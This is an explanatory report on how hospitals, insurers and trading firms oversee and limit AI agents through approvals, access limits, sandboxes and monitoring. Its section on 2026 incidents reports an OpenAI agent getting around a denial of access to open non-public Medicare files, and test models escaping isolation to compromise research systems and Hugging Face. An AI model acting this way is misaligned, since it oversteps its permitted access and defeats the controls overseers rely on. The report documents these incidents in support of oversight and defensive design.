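# AI agents in hospitals, trading and insurance claims: why people still oversee them and how their scope is limited

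## What the agents do and what human oversight means

Hospitals, trading firms and insurers have begun to use AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, forms or order systems. The organizations usually limit which tasks, cases and amounts an agent may handle (its scope) and keep people in a position to approve, check or stop what it does.

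There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Other definitions add a loop. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent repeatedly gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. What happens at one step shapes the next. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. Without a script telling it to, the agent asks whether it should look up the company's expense policy before trying again.

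Older kinds of software lack the loop. Suppose a customer claims $250 from her insurer for food that spoiled when her freezer thawed in a power cut. A chatbot can only tell her whether her type of policy covers food. A fixed-rule program can pay every claim under a set amount from a postcode on the outage list, but it will treat a mistyped postcode as one with no outage. A scoring model returns a number, such as a 3% chance of fraud, and a person or another program has to decide what to do about it. An agent can read the claim, open the policy, find that the postcode doesn't match the address, check the weather record for the right suburb, and then either prepare a payment or pass the file to a claims handler. Real systems mix these types. An agent may use a scoring model as a tool, and fixed rules may limit what the agent can do.

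Some definitions go further and require independence. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes agents as systems that complete tasks "autonomously, without human intervention". Read strictly, that would exclude any agent that waits for human approval, though Ruppert adds that agents work under varying degrees of oversight. It seems better to separate capability from autonomy, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) does. Capability is how well an agent performs on tests, and autonomy is how far it acts without its user. A very capable agent can have almost no autonomy because somebody decided to restrict it.

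### Three ordinary jobs

*General practitioners' continuation and acceptance of medication changes at sectorial transitions* describes how some general practices handle a patient's request for more of a regular medicine, such as blood-pressure tablets. A member of staff checks the request against the patient's list of regular medicines and prepares the prescription, a doctor approves it, and it goes to the pharmacy. To approve a renewal properly, physicians interviewed for *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* usually had to read the patient's history, earlier laboratory results, current prescriptions and past dispensing, but they had too little time for any of this. According to *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, renewal requests at the Mayo Clinic used to reach the doctor without the latest blood pressure, the date of the last visit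 or the relevant laboratory results.

An agent could gather that material and draft a recommendation. A person can then step in when the draft is ready, when the doctor signs, and when the pharmacist hands over the tablets. A clinic can also add an earlier check. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* describes a clinic in Hilo, Hawaii, where the pharmacy service handles renewal requests.

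In July 2025, the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle spoiled food claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* traces one imagined claim for $250 after a 20-hour power cut. Seven agents process the claim. A planner starts the process, and a "cyber" agent monitors data security. One agent checks that the policy covers the loss, one looks for a weather event that matches the claim, one looks for signs of fraud, and one calculates the payment. The last, an audit agent, summarizes the others' work for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches human review less than five minutes after it is filed. Allianz put the compulsory human decision just before payment, though staff could step in sooner, such as at a fraud warning, or later, by auditing files after the money has been paid.

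A stock order moves faster. When a fund manager decides to buy 1,000 shares, the order specifies the stock, the quantity and often the highest acceptable price. A trader or a program determines when to send it and whether to split it into smaller pieces, and software checks it against limits on size and price. The exchange then fills the order by matching it with sellers. A person can intervene before the order leaves the firm, and can cancel any part the exchange hasn't yet filled. Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that brokerage firms are beginning to explore, and describes them as handling nearly every step, from analysing the market to executing the transaction.

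### Severity and reversibility

Severity is how much harm or loss an error in a given case could cause. Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo the action afterwards. Severe errors are often harder to reverse, but not always. A mistaken transfer of a million dollars between two accounts of the same firm is a large error, but one phone call may correct it.

If Allianz pays a $250 spoiled-food claim to someone who wasn't owed it, the company loses only $250 and can ask for the money back, although asking might cost more than it recovers.

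A filled order is harder to take back, because the seller has made a trade too. If an agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 when the manager wanted 1,000, the firm can sell the extra 9,000, but only at the current market price. If that price is $49.50, the mistake costs $4,500 plus fees. In a thinly traded stock, the sale itself may push the price down further. The order is still an error even if the firm happens to sell the extra shares at a profit.

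The harm from renewing a medicine by mistake varies enormously. Renewing a skin cream rarely matters much, but renewing a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys may leave an injury that stopping the drug won't repair. Refusing a renewal can also be harmful, so the physicians in the renewal study had to weigh the risk of renewing a medicine without the necessary monitoring against the risk of leaving the patient without the medicine.

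How easily an action can be reversed also changes as a job proceeds. A doctor can freely withdraw a prescription until the pharmacy dispenses it, a trader can cancel an order until the exchange fills it, and an insurer can hold a payment until the bank sends it. After that, people can only repair an error or compensate for it, so the value of a human check depends heavily on whether it comes before or after that point.

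In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made those classifications, one call at a time. The average is a poor guide to hospitals or trading desks, because almost half the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version of a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and a swallowed tablet or a filled trading order cannot be undone either.

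### Four forms of oversight

Companies often promise a "human in the loop". Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found three meanings of the phrase in use: people directing an assistant, people taking over at key moments such as entering payment details, and people reviewing finished work, as the "checkers" at Goldman Sachs do. The human has quite different powers in each. For the three jobs above, the important differences are when the person checks, how many cases they check, and whether anything is held until they do.

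Approval before action means a person must accept the agent's proposal before it takes effect. It is the only form of case-by-case oversight that can prevent an irreversible error, provided the person notices the error, but every case has to wait for someone to review it. Nemo's agents finish in under five minutes, yet Allianz reports that settlement takes between a few hours and a day. The company doesn't break that time down, but some of it is presumably spent waiting for a claims professional.

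When teams make approval quicker, the review may become less careful. *A Survey of Prescription Errors in Paediatric Outpatients in Multi-Primary Care Settings* describes a fixed-rule program that passes acceptable prescriptions, blocks plainly wrong ones, and sends doubtful ones to a remote pharmacist, who has 20 seconds to respond. One doctor in the general-practice study joked about approving renewals "by placing my elbow on the approve button", then admitted there was some truth in it because the staff who prepared them were so meticulous. Anthropic observes that users of agents, too, sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, and its programming agent, Claude Code, now has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at once. This greatly reduces the number of approvals, but the user approves steps before anyone knows what the agent will encounter, so the user can still intervene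 while the plan runs.

In review after action, the agent acts first and a person checks every case afterwards. This takes about as many staff hours as approval, since someone still reads every file, but the customer doesn't wait. It seems to suit small insurance payments, because a reviewer who finds a wrong payment can try to recover it. It is riskier for prescriptions, because the patient may already have taken a dose by the time a reviewer finds the mistake.

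Any check of this kind also depends on what the reviewer reads. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argued in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* (2026) that oversight must rest on records the agent can't alter, not on the agent's own report of its work. This also applies to approval. In Nemo, one of the agents writes the summary that the claims professional receives, so the professional will find an error the summary omits only by opening the file behind it.

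In a spot check, a person reviews only a sample of cases after the agent has acted. This is far cheaper but prevents far fewer errors. If an agent handles 10,000 claims and gets one in 200 wrong, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the files will see two or three of them, and the other 47 or so will stand. Spot checks mainly help with future claims, by giving the insurer an estimate of the error rate and some warning if it rises. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* mentions a related tool, management dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes so that staff can spot deviations early.

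The power to stop lets a person halt an agent in the middle of a task or switch it off altogether. It causes no delay while things go well, but somebody has to be watching. It can prevent actions the agent hasn't yet taken, such as sending the second half of a large order or making tomorrow's payments. As users of Claude Code gain experience, they tend to shift from approving actions to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic found that newcomers let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

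That swap suits programming, where the typical turn lasts about 45 seconds and a bad edit is easy to reverse, but it works badly in a market where an agent could send many orders before anyone has read the first. The attorney Everett Lupton told Live Science that nobody can track every action of an advanced agent that makes many decisions in a short time, so companies also need limits on access, detailed logs and automatic stops.

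A single job can use several of these forms, depending on how serious an error would be at each step. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that Claude Code can by default read files without asking but needs permission to change them. Similarly, a hospital could let an agent collect laboratory results freely but require a signature for the prescription. Most arrangements also include escalation, in which the agent hands uncertain, complex or out-of-scope cases to a person. Escalation saves the most human time, but it works only if the agent, or the software around it, identifies the cases that need a person.

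### The puzzle

People are cautious with these agents even though the models are capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A $250 food claim looks trivial by comparison. Anthropic nevertheless found some human involvement in 73% of tool calls, and concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

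Part of the gap may come from how agents' abilities are measured. METR's best-known figure is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, but a hospital needs far higher reliability to renew prescriptions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no figure for 99% reliability, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and it cautions that the test tasks are cleaner than real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on messier tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

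Agents' weakness on hard, messy work can't fully explain why teams delegate so little to them, since renewals and small claims are mostly neither hard nor messy. Even teams with access to models that can do a week's expert work keep a person at the point where money is transferred or a prescription is issued.

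## How builders limit an agent's steps and access

Companies rarely publish how they build their agents, so much of the public evidence comes from one study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all gathered between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in full use and six were in pilots. The survey figures below come from the 86 responses about systems in full use or in pilots. Every question was optional, so some have far fewer than 86 answers.

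| Finding about agents in use | Result | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs at most 4 steps before needing a user's input | 47% | 60 |
| Runs at most 10 steps before needing a user's input | 68% | 60 |
| Builders use human evaluation | 74% | 31 |
| Builders rank core technical performance, including reliability, as the top challenge | 38% | 29 |
| Serves mainly the organization's own employees | 52% | 67 |
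| Follows a fixed workflow | 16 of 20 | 20 interviews |

The survey asked how many "steps or cycles" a system could run before it required user input, so one builder might count each tool call as a step and another a whole round of work. Input could mean approval of a payment or just the next question in a conversation. A customer-service agent that looks up an order, answers and waits for a reply would count among the 47%, even though nobody has approved its actions.

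The 74% figure comes from a question about which methods gave builders confidence that their system consistently produced good output. The human methods included crowdsourced ratings and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Builders could choose several methods, and 52% used another AI model as a judge. So the figure doesn't mean that a person checks every case in three-quarters of these systems.

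The sample also wasn't random. The researchers first interviewed teams they knew and expanded from there, and they advertised the survey at events for agent builders, through an online course and on professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Random sampling error alone would give the 68% figure a margin of about 12 percentage points, and the effect of the recruiting methods is unknown. Pan and colleagues recommend reading the results as qualitative evidence of how builders work, not as fixed rates. The step counts also combine all industries, so they can't show whether hospitals allow fewer steps than software companies.

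When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects (89 answers in all), the agents ran longer before needing a user. Teams probably tighten the limits when real users arrive, though some prototypes may have been more adventurous projects that nobody meant to deploy.

### An agent with a fixed route

In the 16 cases with fixed workflows, engineers set the order of tasks in advance, and the agent decided only how to carry out each one. One of these agents, labeled C01 in the study, helps clinicians with prior authorization, a health insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. It always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order.

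Suppose a doctor wants an MRI scan for a patient with a painful knee. An agent built this way would first check whether the patient's plan covers the scan, then compare the doctor's notes with the insurer's criteria for medical necessity, and finally flag risks in the request, such as a missing record of earlier treatment. The agent works alone within each stage, but it can't skip the necessity review because the coverage looks good, or decide to request a different scan to get approval faster.

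An agent that works through its stages in a fixed order can still get one wrong. If it misreads the notes during the necessity review, the mistake carries over into the risk assessment. But the nurses who use its work see every request broken down in the same way, which should make it easier to find where a wrong conclusion came from.

Checking slows these teams down less than might be expected. Interviewed builders said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague, and 15 of the 20 agents could work without anyone waiting for an immediate answer. A nurse can review an insurance request an hour after the agent finishes it, but an agent that talks to customers on the telephone leaves no time for this kind of review.

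Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent updates software to use newer versions of the code it depends on. It works only in an isolated test environment, and its output goes through rigorous automated checks.

### Why builders hold their agents back

Seven of the interviewed teams, including the one behind the insurance agent, had incomplete tests. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but nobody publishes a large set of real insurance requests with the correct answers. The C01 team spent months collecting and labelling examples. Insurers' decisions come back too late to help much. Experts have to read the output until a team has good tests.

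Five teams found that agents made more errors on more complex tasks, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data. This is partly because complex tasks often take more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly. A person who checks the work after ten steps can correct an early error before it affects the next ninety.

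Older computer systems caused problems for five teams, including some already mentioned. These systems had their own security and compliance requirements, so the teams removed functions or used the agent in fewer places.

Upgrading the underlying model was a less obvious difficulty. Teams write their instructions and checks to suit one model's behavior, so a newer model may break the workflow even if it is better overall, for example by returning an answer in a format the next stage can't read. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement.

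When the survey asked builders to rank their challenges, 11 of 29 put core technical performance first, five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance. Core technical performance includes speed and the ability to serve more users as well as reliability, so the 11 weren't all choosing reliability alone. Most respondents were engineers, who may rank legal responsibility low because it is somebody else's job, or because the company's lawyers had already ruled out the riskiest projects.

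Builders said they limited agents partly because the models of 2025 weren't good enough, but they also gave other reasons. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop. The best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of them, and the researchers concluded that the ten-step limit reflected a real lack of ability. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, and today's models are far stronger. A better model makes fewer mistakes on complex work, but a hospital still needs expert-labelled cases to find out how many, and still has to connect the model to its old record system.

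### What each access limit prevents

A step limit controls how long an agent can run before a person checks on it. The interviewed teams used several kinds of access limits to restrict what an agent could read or change during that time.

Six teams gave their agents read-only access, which lets an agent look at data but not change it. One such agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems, writes a report and proposes a fix for an engineer to carry out. In a clinic, an agent with read-only access to the medication list couldn't renew the wrong drug by itself. It could still mislead the doctor with a bad summary, or reveal private information if it had any way to send messages. The privacy risk is common, since 69% of the systems in the survey retrieved confidential data (fewer than 30 builders answered that question).

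One team copied the agent's permissions from the person using it. This stops employees from using the agent to open files they couldn't open themselves, such as psychiatric notes that a hospital receptionist isn't allowed to read. The team admitted that this was hard to get right, because agents could get past the restriction where a tool and a document had conflicting permissions. Copied permissions can also be too broad. A doctor is allowed to prescribe opioids, but an agent that only summarizes the doctor's letters doesn't need that permission.

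A wrapper interface gives the agent narrower access. Engineers place a small set of approved functions between the agent and the real system, and the agent can use nothing else. An insurer could give its claims agent one function for reading a claim and another for proposing a payment, but none for sending money or changing a customer's bank details. The agent then couldn't do either, however it interpreted its instructions. It could still propose the wrong amount unless the engineers also built in a check on amounts. One team in the study had built such a layer around its live systems.

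Three teams used sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can make changes without affecting the live system. One agent rewrites code in a mirrored copy of the company's software, and the changes go into the real version only after automated tests. This suits programming very well but medicine less so, because people can use a copy of the record system to check whether the agent entered a prescription in the right field, but not whether the drug was appropriate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", since engineers have to configure each new capability.

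Some builders required human approval at critical steps for agents that deal with outsiders, where money and customers' trust are at stake. The builders choose those steps in advance, so the agent doesn't judge which cases are important enough to ask about. Allianz, for example, requires a human decision before each payment for spoiled food. Human approval relies more than any of the other limits on a person paying attention.

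Many builders also offered the agent to employees before customers. They explained that mistakes do less harm inside the organization and that colleagues can correct them. This makes sense for an agent that answers questions about holiday leave, but it offers a hospital much less protection, because the nurse using the agent may be an employee but the patient will suffer from the error. The practice isn't universal, since 15 of the 20 agents in the interviews served users at other companies.

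The teams also limited agents through written instructions, which are weaker than the other limits because the agent has to understand and follow them every time. An agent told never to change bank details could still change them if it has a function for doing so. Leaving out that function makes the change impossible, and a limit of this kind is a hard limit when it is enforced by separate software that the agent can't alter.

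### How much has changed since 2025

Many of the interviewed teams used models that are now several generations old, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. In programming, people have let newer agents work longer on their own. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. A stretch that long almost certainly involves far more than ten steps. The length grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed as well as the models' ability.

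Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic says it may not be asking at the right moments.

Across companies that build on Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. One explanation for the lower figure on complex tasks is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

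In August 2026, Anthropic largely stopped asking users to approve Claude Code's actions. A separate automated check now reviews each action by default for individual and small-team subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

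Users had been approving 97% of the individual requests, and a quarter of sessions already began with the requests switched off. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected 39% of them. People seem to think carefully about a few large decisions but very little about a long series of small ones, which is an argument for placing human approval at a few important points. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

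In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) agreed that the automated check was better than constant clicking, but wanted more outside confirmation of the company's safety results. He preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm.

Hospitals and insurers may not have loosened their limits in the same way. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Evidence from outside programming is thin and comes largely from companies with something to sell. Nylas' *The State of Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval, and Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Both figures are weak evidence, but they fit the older finding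 that most organizations keep people involved. The ten-step limit is the 2025 finding most likely to be out of date. Access limits have, if anything, become more important because of what some agents did in 2026.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it first looked for published figures on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. When the system denied it access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. The portal held aggregate data and no patients' medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*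 (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach. It found the breach in August while reviewing billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and didn't email the responsible agency until September 10.

In a more serious case in July, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testing partners had seen its models go beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Fortune (2026) reported that, in another episode, a group of OpenAI agents targeted an outside wiki. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic,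 Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing external systems.

Most of these agents were being tested, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, so the incidents don't show how often an insurer's claims agent would do something similar. An organization that counts on its agent to accept a refusal is relying on the agent's judgment, and the Medicare case is the most relevant one for ordinary employers. That agent was asked to look up some figures, a routine office task, and it treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

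OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if one interacts with the internet unexpectedly (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The Australian government plans to make such reports compulsory (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

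### How banks and hospitals responded

Among companies that use agents, American banks have responded most clearly to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents. In Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, unnamed banking and industry sources said that none of the banks had suffered such an incident, but that several had set up teams to study how the OpenAI models got past their restrictions. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

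Several banks have separated their agents from critical systems and given them fewer credentials. They keep passwords, activity records and security controls out of the agents' reach, so an agent can't give itself more access or alter the evidence of what it did. According to one source, banks also limit how long an agent can work and how much it can do, which caps the cost and the damage if it goes wrong.

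Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. The bank's records would then attribute the agent's actions to the employee, which may mislead investigators. It seems much safer to give the agent its own identity, which can have the same permissions as the employee's.

Four sources said that banks were reviewing "kill switches" for disconnecting a malfunctioning agent. One source added that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent could otherwise halt that work.

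Hospitals have plenty of advice on limiting agents, but there is less evidence that they have followed it. Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) recommends that no agent have broader privileges than the human role it supports, and that medication, clinical orders and payments remain subject to both fixed software rules and human approval. Bettelheim's *Health care's emerging risk* (2026) reports that many health systems are trying to establish safeguards. It cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organizations already had agents in regular use, and 72% of respondents said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department, which makes it possible for hospitals to have agents that IT doesn't know about and so can't restrict.

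Managing agents' identities is another gap. In a survey described in TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*, about 66% of healthcare respondents said their organizations register AI identities and control what they can access. Only 27% were confident they could fully recover if an agent exposed an administrator's credentials. Security companies with products to sell commissioned both surveys, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion.

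Some of the risk comes from ordinary permissions. In a 2024 case described by Bettelheim, an automated note-taker joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Tighter control of the medical records system would not have prevented this, because the note-taker didn't need access to it. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and an executive at Imprivata, the security company behind the survey of 250 officials, suggests giving agents credentials that work for one task and expire after a set time. That would help with agents a hospital has approved, but the Ontario note-taker joined through an old invitation that nobody had cancelled.

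## Hospitals: which tasks agents are given

Hospitals use agents for a lot of administrative work but very little clinical work. In *Health systems scale AI agents*, from Becker's Hospital Review, executives at several large American health systems say most of their agents do administrative work. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham says her organization hasn't broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because governance, security and monitoring have to come first. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine, in Chicago, reports early success in areas where "we can accommodate a reasonable error tolerance".

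### Appointments, bills and insurance requests

At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, AI agents in the call center cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Staff can usually fix a wrong booking with one phone call, so approving every change in advance would take more work than it saved.

Hyro (2026), a company that sells agents to hospitals, surveyed 387 healthcare leaders. More than 94% of health systems with agents used them for rescheduling and cancellations, but only 17% used them to schedule new patients. Hyro attributes much of the gap to poor connections with the medical record. Booking a first appointment can also be riskier because it can involve a medical choice about which specialist the patient needs and how soon. At Duke, an AI system reviews the charts of newly diagnosed cancer patients and works out the right provider and time window. The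 Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes the system as support for the human schedulers.

Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that Amazon announced in November 2026 that its agents can also handle prescription requests by telephone. Taking a request is separate from approving it, so a misheard drug name does no harm if the person who approves the renewal notices the mistake.

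In billing, Intermountain's agents compare clinical notes with each insurer's requirements. Intermountain credits them with a 50% improvement in what happens after an insurer denies a claim. Preparing a prior authorization request is similar work, but a poor request can delay a scan or an operation. Clinicians use the work of the C01 agent described earlier, and the insurer makes the decision.

### Summaries of the medical record

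Duke Health's Scout answers a clinician's question about one patient's record, and every claim in the answer links to the note or test result behind it. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, and it can't search several patients' records at once. Yeh, Gao and colleagues, who work at the institute that built Scout, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks in 11 months (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026).

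In a randomized trial across seven specialties, Scout reduced task time by 38%, and the answers were more complete and no less accurate. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims by hand and found none that were invented, although a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.6%.

The links help a doctor check what Scout included, but the doctor has to open the full record to find what it left out, as with the summaries in Allianz's claims system. Summarizing also isn't clearly separate from judging, since some users asked Scout to evaluate information as well as find it.

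The Mayo Clinic uses automated chart summaries in radiation oncology at its campuses in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota. The first evaluation, in *The Daily Dose* (2026), mainly covered usability and clinician satisfaction, which are weak evidence that the summaries were accurate.

### Calls to patients

The hospital operator UHS uses a voice agent to call patients after they go home. According to Becker's Hospital Review, about 40% of patients answer and 30% complete the call. Those who complete it have a readmission rate about 5% lower than those who don't. The agent may account for little of this difference, because people who are too ill or confused to finish a phone call are also more likely to be readmitted. They are also the patients a hospital most needs to reach. The agent costs about as much as the staff who made these calls at 14 hospitals, so UHS expects to save money only when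 it expands the agent's use to all 29.

HonorHealth, in Arizona, uses agents for the same follow-up work and for testing before surgery, but hasn't yet extended them beyond the departments that tried them first. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, an agent calls or texts patients to prepare them for a colonoscopy. It follows the hospital's protocol and passes clinical questions to a nurse, according to its maker, Luma Health (2026).

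The Duke Cancer Institute has gone further by putting a voice agent on its nurse triage line, which patients call with problems that may be urgent. Hughes reported on December 3 that the institute will extend the agent to all eight of its locations (*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, 2026). In a pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, which must have freed a lot of nursing time. A call could be about parking or about a fever during chemotherapy that needs treatment within hours, so the agent's safety depends on how many of the diverted calls should have gone straight to a nurse.

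### How to split a consultation

In a consultation, gathering information is harder to separate from deciding, because doctors normally do both at once. They think of possible diagnoses as they listen and choose their next question accordingly.

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions patients about their symptoms by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a restricted version called g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"). It can ask patients whatever it needs to but can't give them a diagnosis or recommend tests, drugs or other treatments for their case.

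The conversation has three phases. The agent first asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks questions that help tell them apart. Finally, it summarizes what it has learned and invites corrections.

A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain medical advice. The system doesn't rely on instructions alone, because a worried patient may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. A third agent writes a note for the doctor with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

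The doctor later opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, note and draft message side by side. After making any edits, the doctor either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The doctor still approves the message before it is sent, but doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same job as the AI agent under the same restrictions. One group was made up of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other of early-career primary care doctors. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether the agent or a clinician had questioned the patient.

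| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld medical advice as instructed | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| First-choice diagnosis was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Experts rated the overall result favorably after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

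The human groups were at a disadvantage because they hadn't been trained to take a history by text while withholding their opinion, and doctors in particular are used to giving advice as they go. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. They found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given medical advice, but some cases were doubtful, including one in which it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

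When doctors reviewed g-AMIE's diagnoses, their edits didn't improve them in 93% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. The doctors did consistently correct invented details. Some of their other edits may have served a purpose the expert raters didn't share, such as shortening the note.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could cover about two-thirds more patients in the same hours, though the reviewers found the work mentally tiring.

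### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE had more freedom than g-AMIE because it could tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. To compensate, physicians supervised it much more closely. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed by the AI, faced possible clinical harm or asked to end it.

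The clinic doctor received the transcript, a summary and the possible diagnoses before the appointment. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers hid it from the patient and the doctor.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE had referred to a patient's past surgery as upcoming. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if one conversation in 50 called for a stop, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no stops in 100 conversations.

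The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant, who had mental health complaints or whose primary language wasn't English. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants were generally younger.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56%. For about half the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and most of these diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgment. Many of the clinic doctors had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it.

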